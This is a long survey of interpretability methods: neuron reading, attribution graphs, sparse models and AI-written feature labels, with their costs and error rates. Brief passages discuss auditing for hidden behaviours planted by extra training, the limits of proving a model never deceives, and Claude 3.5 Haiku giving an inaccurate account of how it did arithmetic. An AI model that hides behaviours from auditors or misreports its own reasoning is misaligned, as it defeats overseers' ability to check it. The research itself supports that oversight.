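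There are also fewer neurons to read than dictionary features. In November 2026, *The Residual Stream* (2026), the blog of Neuronpedia, a website where people browse and label the parts of models, announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models, an average of a little under a million per model. At a minute per neuron, one person could read a million in about eight working years, or about seventeen if they read both poles separately. A small team could do that. Larger models have more neurons, and their neurons are more specific. Cammarata found that a small image network has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a bigger one has separate neurons for different cars. Features in a dictionary split in much the same way, but the neurons of a finished model don't change.

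Auditors may not need to read every neuron to find something useful. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that an auditor can compare each neuron before and after a model receives extra training and concentrate on what has changed. This helped auditors find hidden behaviours that the extra training had introduced. The method requires a copy of the model from before that training which the auditor trusts to be clean. Neurons that the researchers chose to detect harmful text generally beat keyword search, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

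The number of neurons a model uses at each token is a bigger obstacle. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Goodfire's result about silencing weak neurons came from a single model. The group repeated the measurement on 23 open models from several developers, counting how many neurons each model must keep at each token to hold the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but in every family of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models, the number needed rose with model size.

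| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Reading neurons instead of dictionary features avoids the dictionary's errors but takes far longer. Preserving the largest Gemma 3 model's predictions almost exactly takes 286,000 neurons for one token, and at a minute per neuron, a person would need more than two working years to read them. The dictionaries for Haiku have only about a hundred active features per token, which a person can read in an afternoon, but those features don't preserve the model's predictions as closely.

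Explaining a single output may require far fewer neurons. inneratom-ai credits Transluce, a research organisation, with showing in 2025 that neuron circuits can be small and still match what the model computes. But a small circuit explains one behaviour that a researcher has chosen. Someone who understands many such circuits could still be unable to explain how the model carries out a long, complicated task in which many of them work together.

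inneratom-ai also questions how tidy the expert neurons really are. A router tends to send similar tokens to the same expert, so the neurons in that expert may look selective only because they see a narrow range of text. In two expert models, the group sorted the same tokens by similarity without using the router, and neurons again looked almost as selective. It had not run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

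These results all depend on the text researchers used. testingthewaters wants tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, strange tokens and new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The commentary also suggests judging an explanation by whether it tells people more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would. Neurons might do better than dictionaries on these unusual inputs, because reading them doesn't require reconstructing the model's activations, a step that can fail. But neuron labels could still be wrong on such inputs. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that, even on ordinary text, has a rare second role related to tornadoes, which a reader could easily miss.

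Readable neurons would therefore help most with the problem of having too many items to read, and they would let people keep and improve the labels they write. They would also help with missing concepts, but in a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, the 2–4% that Cammarata does not yet understand would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. To show that a model never deceives people, researchers would have to find out what those poles do and check the weak and rare responses of all the others.

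Better labels do much less to raise the limit on how many interactions a person can hold in mind. The academics who read Halford's bar charts understood every label and still did no better than chance when five variables interacted. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could read them one by one, but would still have to work out how they produced the answer together.

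## Attribution graphs and circuits too large to follow

Researchers use attribution graphs to work out how a model's features combine to produce an answer. Each graph covers only one output token on one prompt, yet it can have millions of links. Researchers cut it down in several steps to a diagram that fits on a page, and each step leaves something out.

### How researchers build a graph

Ameisen and colleagues begin by replacing the model's MLPs with features from a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature can help imitate the MLPs at its own layer and every later one, whereas a feature in an ordinary transcoder covers only one layer. This makes the graphs shorter. For a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders gave a path of length seven that contained only Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer transcoder reduced it to features in the first layer. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen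 and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer, so if the model really works this way, the shorter graph leaves out part of the mechanism.

The features reproduce the MLPs only roughly. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. Researchers add the missing part back as error nodes, which have no links from earlier nodes, so a trace stops when it reaches one.

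The features may also differ from the units that the model uses. This is normally impossible to check, but Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model whose units they knew. They trained a transcoder on one layer and compared what each real unit adds to the model's activations with the transcoder's closest match. The average similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder, where 1 means the same direction. The researchers had also given the transcoder exactly as many features as there were units, an advantage it would not have with an ordinary model.

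Researchers next freeze attention, which controls how much information each token takes from earlier ones. They record those amounts for the chosen prompt and treat them as fixed numbers, and they also fix the amount by which a separate step rescales the activations. One feature's direct influence on another then involves only multiplication and addition. Because attention is frozen, the graph can't show why the model took information from one token and not from another.

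The strength of each link is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here s is the source feature, t is the target feature, and a(s) is the source's activation on this prompt. The weight w(s→t) is how much each unit of that activation adds to the target's input. The weight covers every direct route between the two features, including routes through the frozen attention, but not routes through other features. Suppose a target has two sources, one with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5, and the other with an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.2. They contribute 1 and −0.6, so the target's input is 0.4, and the target becomes active if 0.4 is above its threshold.

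The number of possible links grows quickly. With the largest dictionaries, an average of 88 features were active per token in an 18-layer research model and 235 in Haiku. At Haiku's rate, a 20-token prompt has 4,700 active features, which form about 11 million pairs. A feature can only influence features in later layers, at the same token or a later one, which rules out about half of the pairs and leaves around 5 million possible links.

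To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues score each node by its influence on the output. They ignore whether links are positive or negative, and scale the links into each node so that they add up to 1. If N is the table of scaled links, the total influence of every node on every other is

B = N + N² + N³ + …

The first term covers direct links, the second covers paths of two links, and so on. For example, if a "Digital" feature provides 0.5 of the input to a "say D" feature, which provides 0.4 of the input to a "say DAG" feature, that path contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the second term.

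The default pruning method for attribution graphs keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the links that account for about 98% of the influence that remains. Its developers describe these thresholds as arbitrary. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of links about 500-fold, and the resulting graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. It often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links.

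The table shows how the threshold affected the graph for one prompt, which asks the 18-layer model to finish the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group". Completeness is roughly the share of important nodes' input that comes from features and tokens still in the graph.

| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
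| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Even 27 nodes are far more than the three or four chunks people can hold in mind at once. Pruning can also remove a feature that has little effect on the chosen token but a large effect on a later one.

Researchers then label the remaining features and put similar ones into groups called supernodes. In the "DAG" example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. For this prompt it only matters that the word starts with D, so the researchers put them in one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method they tried produced all the groups they needed. Some of their choices are debatable. For example, a supernode for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

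The researchers use the supernodes to write a short account of how the model reached its output. They concentrate on the parts that seem interesting and leave out features with obvious roles, such as one indicating that a prompt is about maths. The model needs those features too, so the researchers deliberately do not measure how much of the behaviour the final diagram explains.

Finally, the researchers test the account in the target model. They change the features in one supernode, usually by setting them to the negative of their original values, and see whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Because they keep attention frozen here too, a feature's direct effect on the next one nearly always matches the graph, so only the effects further along are informative. They also pick the range of layers where the change has the largest effect.

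In a broader check on 20 prompts, the researchers removed features one at a time and measured the effects on later features. The graphs' influence scores had a correlation of 0.72 with these effects, but the graphs' predictions were much worse for effects many layers away.

### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". They also recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

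The graph begins with features for the two numbers. Some respond to the exact number, some to its last digit and some to its approximate size. On one path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to a feature for adding two such numbers, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". On another path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to "the sum is near 92". Another path has medium precision. The model combines these results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

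The feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs such features because it can't go straight from the separate numbers to their sum. Suppose a single feature had to be active whenever two numbers add up to 5. Its input is a contribution p from the first number plus a contribution q from the second, and for simplicity its threshold is zero. To be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it needs

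p(1) + q(4) > 0 and p(2) + q(3) > 0

Adding these together and rearranging the terms gives

[p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)] > 0

At least one of the brackets must then be positive, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. An intermediate layer of table entries avoids this.

The tests mostly supported the graph. When the researchers flipped the "ends in 6" features, the path for the last digit collapsed, the "near 92" features barely changed, and Haiku output 98 with high confidence. This fits the account, since the tens digit stayed the same and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they flipped "ends in 9", the output was 91, and by the same reasoning it should have been 92. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

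When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it instead described the method that schools teach, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text that people wrote, but had to develop its own method of doing the calculation. Interpretability is supposed to provide this kind of evidence about the method a model uses, which the researchers could not have got by asking Haiku.

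However, the researchers made many labelling mistakes even here. They mistook the 6-plus-9 feature for one about sums that end in 5, and they had trouble telling apart features that estimate a number's size with different precision. They also struggled to tell whether a feature responds only to certain numbers or just seems to because those numbers are common in the example texts.

Even a complete record of a feature's activity on these sums does not cover everything the feature does. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found the 6-plus-9 feature active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Someone who had studied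 the feature only on sums probably would not have expected it to be active in a citation.

The model may also have a more general method that the graph does not show. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. A transcoder can break that helix into many separate features, which then look like entries in a table. They compare an attribution graph to a trace of one run of a program. The graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. To find a general method, researchers have to compare many prompts. Ameisen and colleagues counted 2,931 features that were prominent in two-digit addition in the 18-layer model alone.

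### The time it takes to read a graph

An experienced reader can sometimes spot the key mechanisms in an attribution graph in under ten minutes. Lindsey and colleagues report that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, though further tests can take longer. Anthropic puts the time at a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. Readers finish this quickly by skipping most of the graph. At a minute per link, reading 20,000 links would take 333 hours, or about two months of full-time work.

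Hours of work on an attribution graph often produce nothing useful. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. They say even these examples cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Computers can compute attribution graphs much faster than people can read them. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), computing a graph took seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. Training the transcoder takes far longer, but a team can use the same transcoder for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training takes about 3,800 hours on an H100 chip for a model with 9 billion parameters.

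Long answers are a bigger problem, because each graph explains only one output token. At two hours per graph, a 5,000-token answer would take one person 10,000 hours to analyze, or five working years. A team could study only the most important tokens, but would first have to identify them.

Groups outside Anthropic have replicated many of the method's original findings, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for tracing circuits in openly available models, with an interface on Neuronpedia, where people later generated over 7,000 graphs. Given the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the small open model Gemma-2-2B activated features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin". It also had shortcuts straight from Dallas to the answer, as Haiku did. But in many other cases, error nodes were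 so common that the researchers could not trace the important circuits.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* was a harder test, because other researchers had already worked out part of the mechanism. Given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, drew a graph for this one prompt and selected up to 160 influential features. It then picked out the clearest ones by hand.

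Some of these features were clearly relevant, but the mechanism looked different from the earlier one. One feature affected the output only for starting years from 06 to 14. Another promoted large numbers largely regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even after 90. The team also found a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think the features' narrow range probably comes from the way sparse transcoders learn. Two careful teams can therefore study the same behaviour with different tools and identify different components, even if both sets help to explain it.

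Tools from 2026 still leave much of the work to people. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends circuit tracing to a model that takes images and text, and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, includes tools for grouping features, but users define the groups. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to an image generator. After pruning, its graphs had a median of 310 nodes for image features and 493 for text features.

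### What the published diagrams leave out

Lindsey and colleagues call their published diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". The full graphs are already simplified, since each describes a replacement model on one prompt with attention patterns frozen.

Frozen attention sometimes hides the part a reader most wants to understand. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers had to run further experiments to find three features that seem to mark the correct answer. They suspect that attention uses these features to find the right option.

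Adding attention to the graph would make it much larger. How much one token attends to another depends on pairs of features, one at each token, so the number of possible explanations grows with the square of the number of features.

Error nodes leave another large part of the computation unexplained. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four transcoder designs on 100 prompts. The best design scored 0.90 on completeness, a measure that gives partial credit when features explain some of a node's input. On a stricter measure, which counts only influence that researchers can trace through features all the way back to the prompt, the best design scored 0.62. The other 38% of the influence started in error nodes.

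Attribution graphs also omit inactive features, such as Haiku's "can't answer" features, unless a researcher suspects they matter and adds them. Grouping features into supernodes by hand removes more detail. Two features in the same supernode may act alike on one prompt but differently on another, which makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism is general.

Attribution graphs are much better at showing that a mechanism exists than at ruling one out. If a graph shows a model working backwards from a user's hint to an answer, and tests support this, that is good evidence that the model did so on that prompt. Lindsey and colleagues think a graph that shows nothing suspicious should only slightly reduce concern that the model is dangerous, because there is a significant chance that the method missed the problem.

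### Training models to have small circuits

Another option is to train models to have small circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with small models trained on Python code. A model's weights are the learned numbers that set how strongly its units affect each other, so a weight of zero means no connection. After each training step, the team set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

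The team tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other unit fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the models depended on it.

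In one task, the model has to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 links. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention step uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. A person can follow this circuit from beginning to end, with nothing left out. (A node here can be as small as one neuron reading one number, so these counts are not directly comparable with those for attribution graphs.)

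A second circuit let the researchers predict a mistake. The model determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. The researchers expected a long list to dilute this average, and the model did omit the second bracket in long nested lists. Such lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. The simplified diagram of this circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 links, but it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons.

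Even these tiny circuits each took a researcher about a day to interpret. The team studied three tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. They could interpret only part of the computation in the circuit that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues say it is a challenge to get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. The most capable models are far larger, and the team thinks sparse models are unlikely ever to match them.

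Sparse models might still help people understand ordinary ones. The OpenAI team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. The team suggests training a bridged model only on an important subject such as deception, which would take fewer resources than covering everything the ordinary model does. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) looks for circuits in ordinary models without training a sparse one.

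A person may not be able to explain every part of a circuit, even a small one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. But one weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways, so what it does in one task may not explain what it does in another.

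Korznikov and colleagues limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Their model has five layers with 8,192 neurons each, and only eight neurons per layer can be active at each token. They trained it on simple children's stories. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the full model gave "eat" a probability of 98%. A circuit of 11 neurons reproduced 95% of that probability. Some of these neurons respond to words in the prompt, one responds to hunger, and others promote verbs. Strongly reversing the hunger neuron made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

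The circuit was only part of the explanation, because "eat" kept about 20% of its original probability when the researchers removed all 11 neurons. They repeated the search on 15 more prompts, and 14 of them had a circuit of at most 50 neurons that met the same standard. The median circuit had 12 neurons.

This kind of sparsity may require a smaller increase in model size than removing connections does. Using 35 versions of the model, the researchers estimated that cutting the active neurons per layer from 64 to 8 requires an MLP only about 2.3 times as wide to predict text equally well. They see this as a possible route to larger interpretable models, but the estimate comes from five-layer models trained only on children's stories. The simplicity of the stories might also partly explain why the circuits are short.

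A larger model would need larger circuits for harder tasks, even if each neuron and connection were easy to interpret. Gao and colleagues expect their method to produce "extremely large and complicated circuits" for complex behaviour in more capable models, and think people may need automated interpretation to understand them. They also think capable models might do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

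## AI models that label features and read circuits

One person working full-time would need 250 years to read the 30 million features in the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku dictionary at a minute each. An AI model could label them all for about $6,000, at the rate that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Researchers call this kind of labeling automated interpretation. The paper used the open model Llama 3.1 70B as its explainer model, meaning an AI model that describes interpretability results for people. Automated interpretation means people don't have to read every feature, but nobody can read millions of labels to find out how many are wrong, so AI models do most of the checking too.

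### Writing a label and scoring it

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method that most later work follows. They recorded where a neuron was active in a large collection of text. GPT-4 then read some of those passages, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. Next, a model that had only the description predicted how active the neuron would be on each token of some test passages. If the description is good, the predictions should match the real activations. The score is the correlation between the two:

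r = cov(a, s) / (σₐ × σₛ)

Here a is the list of real activations and s is the list of predicted ones. The numerator measures how much the two lists rise and fall together, and the denominator adjusts for how much each varies. A score of 1 means they rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means the description doesn't help predict the activations. Researchers call this simulation scoring because the second model simulates the neuron.

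OpenAI published GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, and said they were worse than descriptions written by people. The same project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, so many of them may not have had a good short description. By 2024 the gap with human descriptions had closed, at least for features from sparse autoencoders, where Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as a person's.

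Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues, mostly at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, therefore introduced tests that have yes-or-no answers and take less compute. In detection, a model reads a label and decides which of several passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, each passage has some words marked, and the model decides whether those are the words that activate the feature. A label that names the right words but leaves out their context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

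The table gives the estimated cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scoring model.

| Test | Cost |
|---|---|
| Detection | $588 |
| Fuzzing | $676 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 |

Even detection costs about 29 times as much as writing the labels. For the largest Haiku dictionary, it would cost about $176,000, which a large AI company could easily afford.

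In this work, people mainly checked the tests. They rated how well 81 labels fitted a total of 700 passages, on a scale from 1 to 4. Their ratings correlated at 0.69 with the fuzzing scores, 0.60 with the simulation scores and 0.59 with the detection scores, so the scores reflect human judgement fairly well but far from perfectly. For nearly all of the other features, only AI models have compared the passages with the labels.

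### Labels that are too broad

A label can get a high score even if it is much too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose an explainer model labels it "the word 'stop'", and a researcher tests that label on ten passages of 100 tokens, chosen because the feature is active in them. Each passage contains one "don't stop" or "won't stop", and two passages also contain another "stop" that doesn't follow either word. For simplicity, assume the feature is either on or off.

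The feature is then on for 10 of the 1,000 tokens. The label predicts 12, including all 10 correct ones. When the predictions include every active token, the formula for the correlation simplifies to

r = √[ f(1 − p) / (p(1 − f)) ]

where f is the share of tokens on which the feature is active, and p is the share on which the label predicts activity. With f = 0.010 and p = 0.012, the score is 0.91, which looks excellent.

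In ordinary text, "stop" usually follows words other than "don't" or "won't". Suppose 100,000 tokens of such text contain 100 uses of "stop", and only 10 follow either of those words. Now f = 0.0001 and p = 0.001, so nine out of ten of the same label's predictions are wrong and its score falls to 0.32.

Detection can fail in the same way. Suppose a researcher mixes 100 passages that activate the feature with 100 random ones, and one of the random passages happens to contain "stop". Predictions based on the broad label are right for 199 of the 200. If the researcher replaces the random passages with 100 in which "stop" follows some other word, only 100 predictions are right, which is no better than guessing. Researchers call these replacement passages hard negatives, because they resemble the real examples but don't activate the feature.

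Many published scores come from the easier version of the test. For example, Tigges and colleagues reported 95% accuracy for descriptions of neurons in a comparison with random text. Paulo and colleagues list the choice of inactive passages as something they need to improve.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter standard, under which a neuron should be active on every text that refers to the concept in its label and on no other text. Even the most confident of GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL had high error rates by this standard. Newer explainer models probably do better, but a test on random passages can't show how much better.

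Hard negatives matter most where a dictionary has many similar features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated some of Anthropic's work with open dictionaries for Llama 3.1 and found it difficult to tell features with related themes apart. If a dictionary has dozens of features related to refusing requests, the label "refusing requests" might pass a test on random text for every one of them, but a reader could not use it to identify the one that responds to dangerous chemistry.

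Changing which examples the explainer model sees does not fully solve the problem. When Paulo and colleagues showed it only the passages with the strongest activations, the labels were short and specific but missed many weaker activations. Passages from the whole range of activation strengths produced labels that covered more of the feature's behaviour but were sometimes too broad to mean much.

### Using labels in place of the dictionary

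EleutherAI later tried a much harder test. If labels fully described when features are active, a model could use the labels to work out which features a passage activates, and so replace the first half of the autoencoder, which normally computes this. The researchers used an autoencoder for the open model Gemma 2 9B. The autoencoder has about 131,000 features, of which about 50 are active at any token.

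Llama 3.1 8B used the labels to predict which features were active on the last token of each passage, and identified 42% of the active ones. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B identified 44%. Giving the 8B model each label's fuzzing score raised its figure to 58%, presumably because the scores indicated which labels were reliable.

The model also correctly rejected about 90% of the inactive features. Because nearly all of the 131,000 features are inactive, it would still wrongly count about 13,000 as active, while correctly identifying about 21 of the 50 that are. Only about one in 600 of its positive answers would be right. EleutherAI estimates that a model would have to reject at least 99.9% of inactive features for this method to work. In early experiments, replacing the calculation entirely with labels almost completely destroyed Gemma's performance.

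The labels did better on the features that matter most to the output. The model recognised strongly active features more often than weakly active ones, and the strongest features can preserve much of Gemma's performance even when they make up less than half of those active. The model predicted activation strength poorly, with correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2. So a label can give a person a fair idea of a feature's strongest examples, but it is a poor guide to whether the feature is active in a new passage.

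An explainer model also needs examples to work from. In a dictionary of the same size, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens split into 256-token passages. With 1,024-token passages, the share fell to 5%. A larger sample would contain more examples, but features that respond to very rare situations would still be the last to get labels, and a safety team might care about exactly those situations.

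### How much a score depends on the test

A label's score can also change a great deal when nothing about the feature has changed. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the whole process of labelling and scoring while changing one part of it at a time. They used the small model Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and tested simulation, detection, fuzzing and one other score. For each score they measured its reliability:

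reliability = B / (B + W)

B is how much scores vary between features, and W is how much one feature's score varies when the researchers repeat the test. If B is 0.01 and W is 0.03, the reliability is 0.25, so only a quarter of the variation reflects real differences between features. The researchers count anything below 0.5 as poor. These are the results for Apertus-8B:

| What the researchers changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
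|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Random draw of example passages | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Explainer model | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

(The estimate can fall slightly below zero when there are no consistent differences between features.)

The random draw of passages is the most worrying source of variation because it should not affect the scores. When the researchers drew new passages from the same collection, the ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as often as chance would predict. A researcher who selects the "most interpretable" features to study may therefore be choosing almost at random. Changing the collection of texts could justifiably change the scores, since a feature could be clearer in computer code than in encyclopedia articles. But the scores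 were also unreliable between two collections of general web text.

Average scores varied much less than individual features' scores. Across four collections of text, Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 (chance is 0.5). The labels also stayed similar in meaning while their scores changed, so the problem is at least partly in the scoring. An average over many features can still be informative, but a single feature's score is weak evidence of whether its label is right.

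The design of the dictionary affected scores much less than these choices did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw of passages accounted for 59% of the variation in scores and the design for less than 7%. Researchers who report that a new kind of dictionary is easier to interpret may be seeing the effect of the passages they drew. The study covers only one layer of each model, 100 to 267 features in each test, and a single scoring model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

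### Explainer models that run experiments

In all of these methods, the explainer model reads passages that somebody else chose, but an agent, meaning an AI model that can take a series of actions, can choose its own. If it suspects that the description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, it can try "stop the car" and see whether the feature responds. In 2023, OpenAI found that scores improved when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions after seeing the neuron's activations on those counterexamples.

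Later systems made such experiments the main method. According to Paulo and colleagues, MAIA, an agent built by Shaham and others in 2024, ran repeated experiments to find the best descriptions of neurons in vision models. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents in a similar way on neurons in language models.

Experiments can also show how a feature affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B with no simple pattern in the texts that activate it. When they artificially activated it, the model produced words related to reputation. To test labels for such effects, they had a scoring model read text that the target model wrote with the feature active. The scoring model should assign a good label a higher probability after reading that text than after reading the target model's normal output. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this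 test, so some features that look meaningless may be interpretable if labeled by their effects.

A user of such an agent typically reads its final description and can look through the experiments behind it. This is far quicker than doing the experiments, but the list of passages the agent tried doesn't show which ones it missed. If neither the agent nor the reader has the concept that a feature responds to, neither is likely to propose the right test.

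### Reading attribution graphs automatically

Even when each feature has a label, someone still has to work out how the features act together. People usually group the features into supernodes by hand, and reading one graph takes an hour or two, but newer systems have automated much of this work.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) uses fixed rules to group features. An AI model first writes four or five short prompts that vary the concepts in the original one. The researchers measure how each feature responds to these prompts, and the rules use the results to give it a role and a name. For example, the rules name one feature "Say (capital)" because, on the new prompts, it is active on "the" and "as" wherever "capital" comes next. A reader who saw only the original prompt, "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", might think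 the feature responds to the word "is", where it is most active.

The graph for that prompt had 1,182 features, and the method placed 458 of them in eight supernodes. A human annotation of the same prompt had 21 features in five supernodes. Birardi and Paulo compared the two sets of groups by using them to try to change the model's answers. They took prompts about the other 49 states, weakened the features for each state and its capital, and strengthened those for Texas and Austin. The answer changed to Austin for 40 of the 49 states with the automatic groups for Texas, 38 with the human ones and none with random features. They counted a state as a success if any of several combinations of groups worked.

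The method did less well on some other subjects. When the researchers swapped the characters in questions about who wrote a book, the answer changed as intended in 78% of cases. The figure was 42% for company founders and 19% for painters' first names. With random features, it was never above 8%. The researchers could not tell whether the failures came from the groups, the graphs or the transcoder.

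Anyone who doubts one of these groups can trace each feature back to the rule that put it there, which is much harder when an AI model makes the decision. But people still have to trust the rules. Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds on a few early examples and did not measure how much small changes to the thresholds would affect the results.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works with neurons instead of transcoder features. For each neuron, the system calculates which words in the prompt activated it and which possible next words it promoted or suppressed. This can capture more than a few short example passages can. *ADAG* reports that after the first three layers, the eight tokens before a neuron's response were increasingly insufficient to explain it. An algorithm then groups neurons with similar causes and effects, and AI models write, score and summarise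 the labels. A person chooses only the number of groups.

Arora and colleagues compared the AI-written labels with an expert's on eight groups of neurons that people had already chosen. The AI and the expert had almost the same average score for describing what activates the neurons (0.77 and 0.78), but the AI scored higher for describing the neurons' effects (0.81 and 0.65). The comparison favours the AI because the researchers used the same scoring method to choose the best of its 20 attempts, and the expert did not get 20 attempts.

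The researchers also ran the whole process on questions about state capitals. One group of neurons it found had the label "Dallas Texas". When they switched those neurons off, the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. This result supports the label without anyone having to read the neurons' examples. Most of the other groups had little effect on the answer when switched off one at a time, so this kind of test gives less evidence about whether their labels are right.

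The simplest approach is to have a language model group the features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five example texts and the words the feature promotes. The model then sorted the 50 most influential features into groups, added the others in batches, and tidied up the result. This cost about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585. They instructed the model to leave out nearly all features about grammar, which makes the diagram clearer but assumes that grammar seldom matters.

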